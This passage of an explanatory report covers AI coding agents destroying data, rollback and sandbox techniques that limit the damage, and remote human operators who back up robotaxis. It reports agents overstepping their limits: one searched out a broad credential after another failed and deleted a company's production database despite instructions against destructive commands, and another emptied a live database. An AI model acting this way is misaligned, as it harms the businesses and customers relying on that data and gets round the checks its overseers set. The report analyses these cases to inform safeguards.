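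Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and the disruption lasted more than a day. On the Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. A deletion can therefore disrupt businesses and their customers even if all the data is later restored.

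Later retellings have introduced errors. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", but Cursor is a separate company's product that was using Anthropic's model.

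Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already had tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because Abdelwahab lists limits by project and environment but none by type of action. Even a narrower token might therefore not have been confined to managing domains.

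Crane also published the agent's written explanation, which listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own both warned against destructive commands, but neither stopped the agent. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

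A sandbox that only restricted writing to the developer's computer would not have saved the database, because the agent changed nothing there. Blocking the agent from reading the file with the token would have worked, as would a network allowlist that excluded Railway's API or a credential that covered only domains.

Railway could also have limited the damage by delaying the deletion. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to cancel, but the API had no such delay. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee told another customer that API deletions were immediate and permanent. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left ample time to cancel the deletion.

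### A live database mistaken for a test database

The July 2026 case also involved a valid credential, but this time the developer had deliberately given the agent access to the live system. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself.

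The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma does this with a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and started to rebuild them from outdated instructions. Nearly 130 entries about software tools were lost, along with users, reviews and ratings. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old instructions did not include them. The agent noticed and reported its mistake, and the developer recovered part of the data from backups and other sources.

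Either a separate test database or a read-only credential for the live one would have prevented the loss. A warning in the tool might not have prevented it. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* explains that versions since 6.15 block the most destructive commands from any agent they detect until a person consents. But the command in this case was nominally a comparison, so a safeguard that looks for commands known to be destructive could easily miss it.

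In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) blames such losses on tools rather than agents. Prisma was promoting a new version at the time, but the July case supports the argument. If a tool empties whichever database is specified as disposable, one wrong address causes a total loss, and a tired person could make the same mistake.

### The lost television series

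The Swedish broadcaster TV4 found that a person had mistakenly deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The raw footage survived, but editors had to edit the season again, and the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. TV4 denied an October 2026 report in the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted the edit. That report relied on unnamed sources, who said the production company had given an agent access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*).

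TV4 has a stake in the answer, but it gave its account on the record, which Aftonbladet's sources did not. The case should therefore not count as an agent's failure without better evidence. A working backup on a separate system would have saved the edit no matter who or what deleted it.

None of these cases shows how often agents destroy data. People post about disasters, and nobody counts the uneventful runs.

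### Snapshots and copy-on-write

Rollback starts with a snapshot, a record of a system's state at one moment. The simplest method is to copy everything, which takes longer as the system grows. Copy-on-write avoids most of that work by marking the existing data as read-only and copying a piece of it only when a program changes that piece. The work of taking a snapshot then depends on how much data has changed rather than the system's total size.

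This suits agents because most of their actions change very little. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that an average step by agents repairing software changed about 0.005% of the data in files and 12.2% of the data in memory.

The DeltaBox sandbox keeps files in layers. After an action, it freezes the layer that holds the latest changes and adds an empty one on top for the next changes. To roll back, it returns to an earlier stack of layers and discards the later ones. It saves the running programs at the same moment by keeping a frozen copy of the agent's process. If it restored only the files, a program could keep using data in memory from a file that no longer exists.

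The researchers tested DeltaBox on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. The agent used tree search, repeatedly returning to earlier states to try different sequences of actions. Saving a state took 10.83 milliseconds, but the agent never had to wait because this happened while the model was producing its next response. Rolling back took 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 milliseconds when the frozen process was no longer in memory. In the same test, two other sandboxes, E2B and CubeSandbox, took about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds to save a state and 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to restore one. A third method, which copied the files back and repeated all the agent's earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds to restore a state. Saving and restoring took up 39% to 51% of the running time with the older methods and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

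Those speeds matter most for tree search and for training models, where an agent may go back to earlier states hundreds of times. A snapshot that takes one second is usually fast enough to protect against an occasional bad command, since the model often takes longer than that to respond. The experiment measured speed rather than damage avoided. DeltaBox restores the task's project files, but not files the agent changed or deleted elsewhere in the virtual machine.

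### Transactions

A snapshot is only useful if something triggers the rollback. Databases handle this with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) applies the idea to single commands. Its prototype runs commands that only read, blocks those on a list of destructive commands, and takes a snapshot before running any other command. If that command ends with an error, the prototype restores the snapshot. Otherwise it keeps the changes.

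Yan reports that the prototype blocked all 20 destructive commands and rolled back all 20 failures. But the test was small, with ten scenarios, half ordinary and half designed to cause trouble, in a Python project of about 250 MB. The agent ran on a model with about 26 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading model.

The 100% interception rate covers only commands on the list. Rashidi's survey includes a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, which found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them could be evaded, depending on the type of evasion.

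A more serious weakness is that the rollback rule treats a command as a failure only if it reports an error. If a command deletes the wrong directory and finishes normally, the prototype counts it as a success and discards the snapshot that could have reversed the deletion. In the home-directory case and the July database case, the tools did exactly what the agent told them. Yan's rule is better suited to half-finished work, such as an installation that stops midway and leaves a project unusable.

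The stated cost is also too low. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan calls the difference of 1.82 seconds a 14.5% overhead, but it is

1.82 / 4.69 ≈ 39%.

Most of the extra time went on copying the whole project, which copy-on-write would largely avoid.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, a system with a better trigger. CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the proposed command inside it and withholds the output from the agent. It then lists the command's effects for an approver, who decides whether the user's task permits them. If the approver rejects them, CAPER restores the snapshot. An approver who learns that a command deleted 48,218 live files has a much easier decision than one who must predict this from the command's text. But the approver can still be wrong, and CAPER can only reverse effects inside the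 container, so it turns off outside network access while the command runs and reports any attempt to connect.

### Compensating actions

A local snapshot cannot undo a change that an agent makes on another company's computers. The agent has to send a second request that reverses the first, such as cancelling a booking. Engineers call this a compensating action. Yan gives the example of an agent that rents a cloud server and then fails a later check, so the rollback has to include shutting the server down. The software around the agent would need a way to reverse every request it allows.

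The agent would also need to check whether its first request took effect. Suppose it requests a refund, the shop pays it, and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive the money twice. If it gives up, its records will be wrong.

*Atomix* (2026) tests a system for such cases on τ-bench's simulated shop. The system retries failed calls, reverses effects that should not remain, and avoids repeating requests that have already worked. The researchers made tool calls fail at random and counted a task as successful only if it left no duplicates or unreversed changes. At a fault rate of 30%, the system completed 57% of 30 tasks, while six alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. One of the six was a saga, the standard arrangement of compensating actions that Yan recommends, so a list of reverse actions is probably not enough alone.

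A seventh alternative, which returned to a checkpoint and replayed the actions from there, completed 16 of the 30 tasks (53%). *Atomix* completed 17, a difference too small to favor it over checkpoints in general. *Atomix*'s advantage was clearest when a call took effect but failed before returning a response. The faults were all technical, so the results do not show how well either method would repair a wrong decision by the agent.

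### Delayed deletion

A service can make its own deletions reversible by delaying them. Abdelwahab described Railway's method before the PocketOS incident. When a customer deletes a volume, the system marks it for deletion but keeps the data for 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to deletions made through the API and to backups.

Unlike a compensating action, delayed deletion doesn't require reconstructing anything, and it works even if the agent had a valid credential and the command succeeded. But somebody has to notice the mistake in time. The delay can also confuse people and programs that check whether a deletion worked. In August 2026 a Railway customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions had no effect, after repeating them because the volume was still listed. An agent could make the same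 mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete the data. A clear status such as "deletion scheduled" would reduce that risk.

### Effects that nobody can reverse

Rollback does not undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email. A snapshot can return the agent's computer to its state before the email was sent, but the message is already on someone else's server and the recipient may have read it. Sending a correction does not remove the original. Rollback can also make things worse, because the restored agent has no record of sending the message and may send it again.

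A payment is partly reversible. The recipient can return the money, or a bank may be able to recover it, but either way somebody else has to cooperate. If the agent has paid a fraudster, there may be nobody to ask. Even a prompt refund does not undo harm done while the money was gone, such as a missed wage payment.

Disclosing a secret is the hardest of the three to repair. The owner of a leaked password can replace it, but this does not reverse anything the thief already did with it. A patient cannot replace a leaked medical history, and no compensating action can make people who have read it forget it.

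The best protection against effects like these is to hold the action back until someone or something has checked it. Dong and colleagues, whose system reverses nothing outside the sandbox, mention deferring outputs as one option. An agent's emails could wait in an outbox, and its payments in a queue, until the whole task has passed its checks. They are easy to cancel before then because nothing has been sent. The delay matters little for a monthly invoice but makes a live conversation with a customer impractical.

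### The cost of restricting too much

Every limit that prevents damage can also prevent useful work. An agent without network access cannot download a missing package. An agent without live data may be unable to reproduce a fault that occurs only in one customer's records, or may write a fix that works on ten invented records but fails on the real ones. Sandboxed database programs often cannot connect, for the reasons described earlier.

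Few studies measure how many tasks fail because a sandbox is too strict. Yan tried to run Google's Gemini CLI without a person present, and every attempt failed because the program stopped to ask the user to sign in. This login requirement is an obstacle to unattended work, but it is not a limit on files or the network, so the failures don't show how often such limits stop a task.

A simple calculation shows what such a figure would be worth. Suppose a sandbox makes 3% of an agent's tasks fail that would otherwise have succeeded, and each failure costs $10 of somebody's time. The sandbox then costs 0.03 × $10 = $0.30 per task. If it prevents a disaster that would cost $50,000, it pays for itself when the chance of that disaster is above

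$0.30 / $50,000 = 0.000006 per task,

or about one in 167,000. On these invented numbers, a company with a valuable database should accept a lot of inconvenience. For a hobby project that its owner could rebuild in an afternoon, at a cost of perhaps $200, the break-even chance rises to one in 667, and a strict sandbox is much harder to justify.

The calculation assumes that people leave the sandbox on. Rashidi's survey describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. The review found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. Users who find constant approval unbearable will choose unrestricted access, so a sandbox that is too strict may leave them with no protection.

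Restrictions can also lead an agent to look for ways around them. The PocketOS agent started searching for a token after a credential failed, though the failure itself was harmless. An agent that can report a missing permission and stop has less reason to look for a workaround.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by putting more into the sandbox instead of giving the agent access to things outside it. They can install the packages a project needs in advance and supply a disposable copy of the database with the personal details removed. The review of misuse reports proposes a similar approach for files, in which the agent's changes wait in a staging area where the user can inspect them and use snapshots to correct mistakes. The agent can then work without constant approvals, although someone still has to read the changes before accepting them.

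## How do remote human operators back up an autonomous system?

An agent that can report a problem and stop needs somebody to report it to. Robotaxi companies have remote staff who do this work on a large scale, responding when driverless cars signal that they need guidance. Regulators and legislators have questioned the companies about the work, so more is known about human fallback in robotaxis than in most other systems.

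### Advice, control and recovery

In remote assistance, a remote operator advises the machine, which still controls its own movements. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. If neither gets a vehicle moving, the company sends someone to drive or tow it away, which is called field recovery.

California's rules make the same distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a remote driver performs part or all of the driving task in real time. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal when it meets a situation it cannot manage, or alerts the vehicle that it needs to stop safely.

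Most American driverless-vehicle companies rule out remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote staff of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Aurora built its trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter to the US Senate, an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere, the letter states more strictly that the car must be stationary. Remote driving is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for field staff or the emergency services. Tesla's operators can also move a car a short distance forwards or backwards.

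Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, says it has never used remote driving. But for cars stuck beside the shoulder of a fast road, it has built a tool that lets an operator prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, operators had used it only in training. Waymo classes this as assistance, though the operator does at least a little of the driving by choosing when the car moves and at what angle.

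### One request, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi arrives at a crowded pick-up area and finds its lane blocked. The letters from Waymo and Motional, another robotaxi developer, describe roughly this procedure:

1. The driving software detects that the situation is unusual. Motional's car comes to a safe stop. Waymo's car may keep moving, and may send a request even when it could proceed confidently without help.
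2. The car sends its question to an operations centre, where a person can see the surroundings through its outside cameras. Motional's car also sends a proposed plan. Waymo's system assigns the question to a free agent with a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round the blockage.
4. The car continues to monitor the road while it waits. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.
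5. When an answer arrives, the driving software checks it against what the sensors now detect. It can carry out the suggestion, delay it or reject it.
6. The agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

In one case that Waymo describes, a remote human agent suggested a route, and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to cross its path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room and rejoined traffic with the agent's help.

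Waymo says the average time between a request and an answer is "a matter of seconds". That is too slow to avoid a collision, so the car has to do that itself. Some requests are much simpler, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean.

All seven companies that answered the Senate say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This is easier to believe when the sensors can detect the danger directly, such as a cyclist, than when the car requested help because it could not interpret the scene. In Austin, for example, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

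### The minimal risk condition

A vehicle's request for help sometimes goes unanswered because the connection fails or every remote operator is busy. The vehicle then needs to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that makes a crash less likely when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Aurora's trucks would pull off the motorway. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one.

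If the problem remains, Motional's car stays where it is until field staff arrive. A slow reply from the remote operator should therefore delay the car without making it less safe. Senator Edward Markey's office objects in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that this assumes the car can find and reach a safe place without help. The assumption is weakest when the car's own perception has caused the problem. California now requires manufacturers to describe how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition, and how the vehicles would make a controlled stop if a failure prevented them from reaching it.

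Even a successful stop can endanger other people. A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane may protect its passengers but block an ambulance, so the company still needs people who can clear the road quickly.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions about their remote staff. He asked who these workers were, where they worked, how long messages took to reach them and how often they intervened.

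Waymo gave the clearest account of its staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. About half the agents worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad. Those staff need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Only a team in the United States handles the most complex work, such as dealing with collisions and the police.

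The companies' figures for network delay vary widely. The table gives the time a message takes to travel one way, in milliseconds (ms). These figures come from the letters and the companies' later correspondence with Markey's office. A dash means that neither contains a figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | – |
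| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving unsafe, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres a second, so it travels 1.3 metres in the extra 100 ms needed to reach Waymo's staff abroad. If a staff member takes five seconds to study the scene and answer, the car could travel 67 metres. In remote assistance, the person's thinking time therefore matters much more than the network delay, and safety depends on the car checking the answer when it arrives.

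Network delay directly affects remote driving because every steering or braking correction arrives late. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 ms. Tesla's missing figure is therefore the most important gap in the table. Tesla does say its system checks connection quality before accepting remote commands.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often people intervene. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that companies measure remote sessions differently, so the numbers could be misleading. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and said a raw count of requests would reveal little about its cars' performance, since the cars resolve most requests themselves.

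May Mobility and Waymo are right that raw session counts can mislead, since a check for a forgotten umbrella and a route around a crashed lorry might each count as one session. But Markey also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan, and answering that would have addressed much of this problem. The companies could have given a rate per thousand miles for each type of request.

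Motional came closest to describing a trend. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, after the car got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, that share had fallen to about 6%. This suggests the car had learned to handle a common problem, but these figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of interactions went up or down.

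### Why the staffing ratio cannot replace the missing figure

Waymo's numbers work out at one agent on duty for about 43 vehicles. It is tempting to conclude that the cars rarely need help. The ratio does put a limit on how much help they can receive. Seventy agents, working around the clock, provide

70 × 168 hours × 60 = 705,600 minutes of staff time a week.

That is at most about 1.8 minutes per ride across 400,000 rides, or 10.6 seconds per mile, so people in the Philippines clearly aren't driving these cars.

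Below that limit, the number of interventions can vary widely, because it also depends on how long each one takes and how much of the time agents are busy. If agents are busy 80% of the time and each session takes 15 seconds, they would handle about 2.26 million sessions a week, or one every 1.8 miles. If they are busy 20% of the time and each session takes two minutes, they would handle about 70,600 sessions a week, or one every 57 miles. The same 70 people could therefore produce rates that differ by a factor of 32.

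The ratio of 70 human agents to 3,000 cars is hard to interpret. Some of the agents belong to the emergency team and may spend a long time on one collision. Not all the cars are on the road at once, and a company may employ more people than it usually needs so that it can cope with a bad evening. A low ratio of staff to vehicles could also mean that cars wait too long for help. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need the number of answered requests, the time people spend on them and the waiting times.

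### Operator minutes and operator cost

The companies themselves have to watch the same quantities, because they determine what human fallback costs. Let *m* be the minutes of human help that a vehicle needs per hour of operation, *u* the share of paid time in which operators are busy, and *w* the hourly cost of an operator. Then

**operator cost per vehicle-hour = *w* × *m* / (60 × *u*)**

For example, suppose a car needs two minutes of help an hour, and operators cost $30 an hour and are busy half the time. The company then pays for four minutes of operator time per vehicle-hour, which costs $30 × 4/60 = $2, and each operator can support 15 cars. Having someone drive one car remotely for the whole hour costs at least $30, which saves little or nothing compared with a driver in the seat. If all of Waymo's 3,000 cars were on the road, it would pay for 1.4 minutes of operator time per vehicle-hour,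 or $0.70 at the same assumed wage.

Keeping operators busier lowers costs but makes cars wait longer. Standard queueing theory gives the average wait if requests arrive independently and at random and session lengths are exponentially distributed. With one operator who is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is four times the average session length, or two minutes for sessions averaging 30 seconds. With ten operators sharing one queue and equally busy, it drops to about six seconds. The shorter wait is a strong reason to use a shared pool, as Waymo does, and gives large fleets an advantage over small ones.

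The calculation fails when many cars need help for the same reason at the same time, as in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025. A company that has staffed for independent requests then has far too few people. According to its letter, Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and can add people, transfer sessions to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Taking cars out of service loses fares, but it is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on finding more staff at short notice.

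### Robots that people steer more directly

Other robots combine advice and direct control differently, largely because their mistakes and delays have different consequences. A pavement delivery robot moves at about walking speed and can usually stop without blocking traffic, so direct control is less dangerous than on a road. Kiwibot, an early delivery company, had workers in Colombia plot its robots' routes a few seconds at a time, with each worker handling up to three robots. Each hour of robot operation therefore required at least 20 minutes of paid work, which would cost at least $10 at the hypothetical wage of $30 an hour. Few food deliveries could cover that cost, so such a company needs cheaper labour or more capable robots.

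A robot arm that sorts parcels in a warehouse is fixed in place, so it can wait safely for help. When it cannot tell how to grip an object, a remote worker can mark the right spot on a camera image and leave the movement to the robot. Plus One Robotics, which sells such systems, has advertised that one worker can support as many as 50 robots, which works out to 1.2 minutes of paid work per robot-hour. Remotely driven forklifts are a harder case because they carry heavy loads near people and need continuous attention.

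Humanoid home robots may need the most human help, because every home is different and a chore such as loading a dishwasher involves many delicate movements. When the company 1X began taking orders for its Neo robot in October 2025, it offered to have its staff remotely operate the robot for chores it could not yet do alone. Each of these chores occupies a worker until it is finished and lets a stranger see inside the home, whereas Motional's remote staff have no access to the cameras or microphones inside its cars. The labor cost makes more sense for 1X if the sessions also teach the robot to do the chore by itself.

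### Interventions as training data

Each intervention can produce a training example that records what the machine sensed, what it proposed and what a person chose instead. Motional writes that route plans reviewed by its staff, combined with the car's own data, can become "high-confidence training data" and reduce the need for help across its fleet. These examples are valuable because they come from situations that were difficult for the car, while most ordinary driving adds little new information.

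Remote driving and remotely operated humanoids produce more detailed records than remote assistance does, including movements that a model can learn to imitate. A remote assistant's approval of a route only shows which plan the person accepted.

A system that waits for the car to request help collects data only on situations in which the car detected its own uncertainty. It misses errors the car made with high confidence, unless somebody finds them later from a crash, a complaint or a review of the logs. The number of requests can therefore fall because the car has improved or because it has become overconfident, and a company needs independent measures of safety to know which.

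The remote operator's answer may also be wrong. Aurora and May Mobility review recorded sessions for mistakes, and May Mobility turns poorly handled sessions into simulations for training its staff. The same review could keep bad advice out of the data used to train the driving software.

### Hidden human work

A company can also use people to make a product look more automated than it is. Nate was a shopping app that offered to complete purchases on any retailer's website with one tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities and wire fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, except in rare cases that needed a person. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders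 by hand.

The alleged fraud was in what investors were told about Nate's use of people, not in the use itself, since many companies begin with manual work and automate it gradually. The distinction affects the company's prospects because a million extra orders cost little if software completes the purchases, but if people do, the company needs more workers for every increase in sales.

Customers have reasons to care as well. A person who types in an order may see the buyer's address and payment details, and orders can pile up when too few people are working. Unlike Nate, the robotaxi companies acknowledge their remote staff and describe what they do. But they withhold the figure that would show how much their services depend on those people, so investors and regulators largely have to trust what the companies say about it.

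### California's rules and federal proposals

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. When local officials send an electronic order to clear an area in an emergency, companies must direct their vehicles to leave within two minutes.

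The 30-second rule took effect on 1 July. It covers both a dedicated telephone line and a voice link at the vehicle. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation, so a recorded message or a general call centre would not be enough. Remote staff must also be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow an emergency worker's instructions.

Remote drivers and assistants need training and a valid driving licence. California accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can continue to use staff in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working period, but those who drive lighter vehicles have no such limit.

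The rules also replace disengagement reports, which recorded when the autonomous system shut off or a test driver took over, with reports of each immobilisation. An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies must report how long the vehicle stood there and whether it blocked emergency workers. This should reveal many of the failures that affect other road users. It will not fill the gap in the companies' answers to Markey, because a car that receives advice and drives on has not been immobilised.

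Federal action has been slower. On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to investigate the companies' remote operations. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that in July the Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. That month NHTSA also began replacing its 2017 guidance on automated driving. The agency will publish drafts topic by topic, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists remote assistance among the topics.

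Congress has considered stricter measures. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a July bill that would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from impeding emergency operations. A larger transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require the remote assistants and remote drivers of driverless commercial vehicles to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). It had not become law by 6 November, when Davis's *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026) urged Congress to abandon it.

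Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, reports that a revised Washington, DC, bill of 9 November would let a city department set ratios of remote operators to vehicles and limit operators' hours. A ratio is easy to inspect, but one that suits cars needing help every 57 miles would provide far too few operators for cars needing it every two miles. A limit on waiting time, like California's 30 seconds for emergency calls, lets each company work out how many operators it needs and would still apply as the cars improve.

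## Why does human fallback fail?

A remote operator can answer within seconds and still be wrong. Even careful operators fall behind when one event causes hundreds of machines to need help at once. People who rarely find mistakes also tend to stop looking for them.

### The Austin school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has published a preliminary account based on video. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

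1. An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and stopped. The road has no central divider, so traffic on both sides had to stop, and the Waymo car was the first to do so.
2. Three other vehicles drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
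6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

There was no crash. The Waymo car had noticed the bus, stopped and asked a sensible question. Until it received the answer, it had behaved better than the human drivers around it, five of whom passed the bus illegally.

The NTSB does not explain why the assistant answered "No". Traffic flowing past the bus may have made it look as if nobody had to stop, but that is a guess.

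Senator Markey and some other members of Congress worry that remote staff abroad may not know American roads. The assistant in this case worked in the United States, so a rule against overseas staff would not have prevented the mistake. But one error in Michigan doesn't show that staff in the Philippines are as good as those in the United States. Waymo would have to publish error rates for each centre to settle that question.

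The case also shows a gap in the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. School bus laws protect children who have not yet stepped into the road, so a car's sensors may detect nothing in the way even when driving on is reckless.

### School bus violations with other causes

Software, rather than remote staff, caused some of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Waymo's recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), attributes a series of incidents in autumn 2025 to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on because their software determined that they were in its way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this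 fault and finished updating the affected cars on 17 November.

The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

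The query does not establish that the fix failed, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the Austin case. Neither agency has published how many of the later violations happened after a person answered the car's request for help. That number matters for choosing a remedy, because better training for remote staff would not help when a car misjudges a school bus without asking anyone.

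After documenting 19 violations, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when pupils are picked up and dropped off. NHTSA then asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Such a pause would lose the company some fares at busy hours, but it works whatever caused the violations.

### How far to trust one answer

A car that asks for help usually has some evidence of its own, and a sensible design would combine that evidence with the answer. Suppose a car's software puts the chance that a bus's signals are on at 90%, and remote assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. These numbers are invented. If the assistant answers "No", Bayes' rule gives the chance that the signals are on after all:

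(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

A 16% risk is far too high when children may be crossing, so the car should stay where it is, even though the assistant is almost always right. If the initial risk had been 50%, the same answer would have reduced it to 2%.

A second assistant who independently answered "No" would bring the 16% down to about 0.4%. In practice the two would look at the same camera images, and a bad image could mislead both, so the gain would be smaller. A second opinion also takes more staff time. It is worth having when one wrong answer is dangerous and waiting does little harm. A stopped school bus is a good example, because it normally moves on within a minute or two.

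Companies could also measure how often their assistants are wrong by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into ordinary requests and counting the mistakes. Companies that review recorded sessions already have the material for this.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune reports that some Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights with hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of junctions and drivers had to swerve around them. One resident found five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

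Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they worked in smaller power cuts. The number of people needed to answer them grew with the number of cars that could encounter dark traffic lights at the same time. Few cars need this confirmation on an ordinary day, so routine operation didn't reveal how many staff a large power cut would require.

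Shortly after the event, Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the mobile network might have failed or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later explanation points to the backlog instead, but the possibility of rejected advice still matters. If a company makes its cars more likely to reject human answers because of a case like Austin, more of them may stay stopped in a case like San Francisco.

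### How a backlog grows

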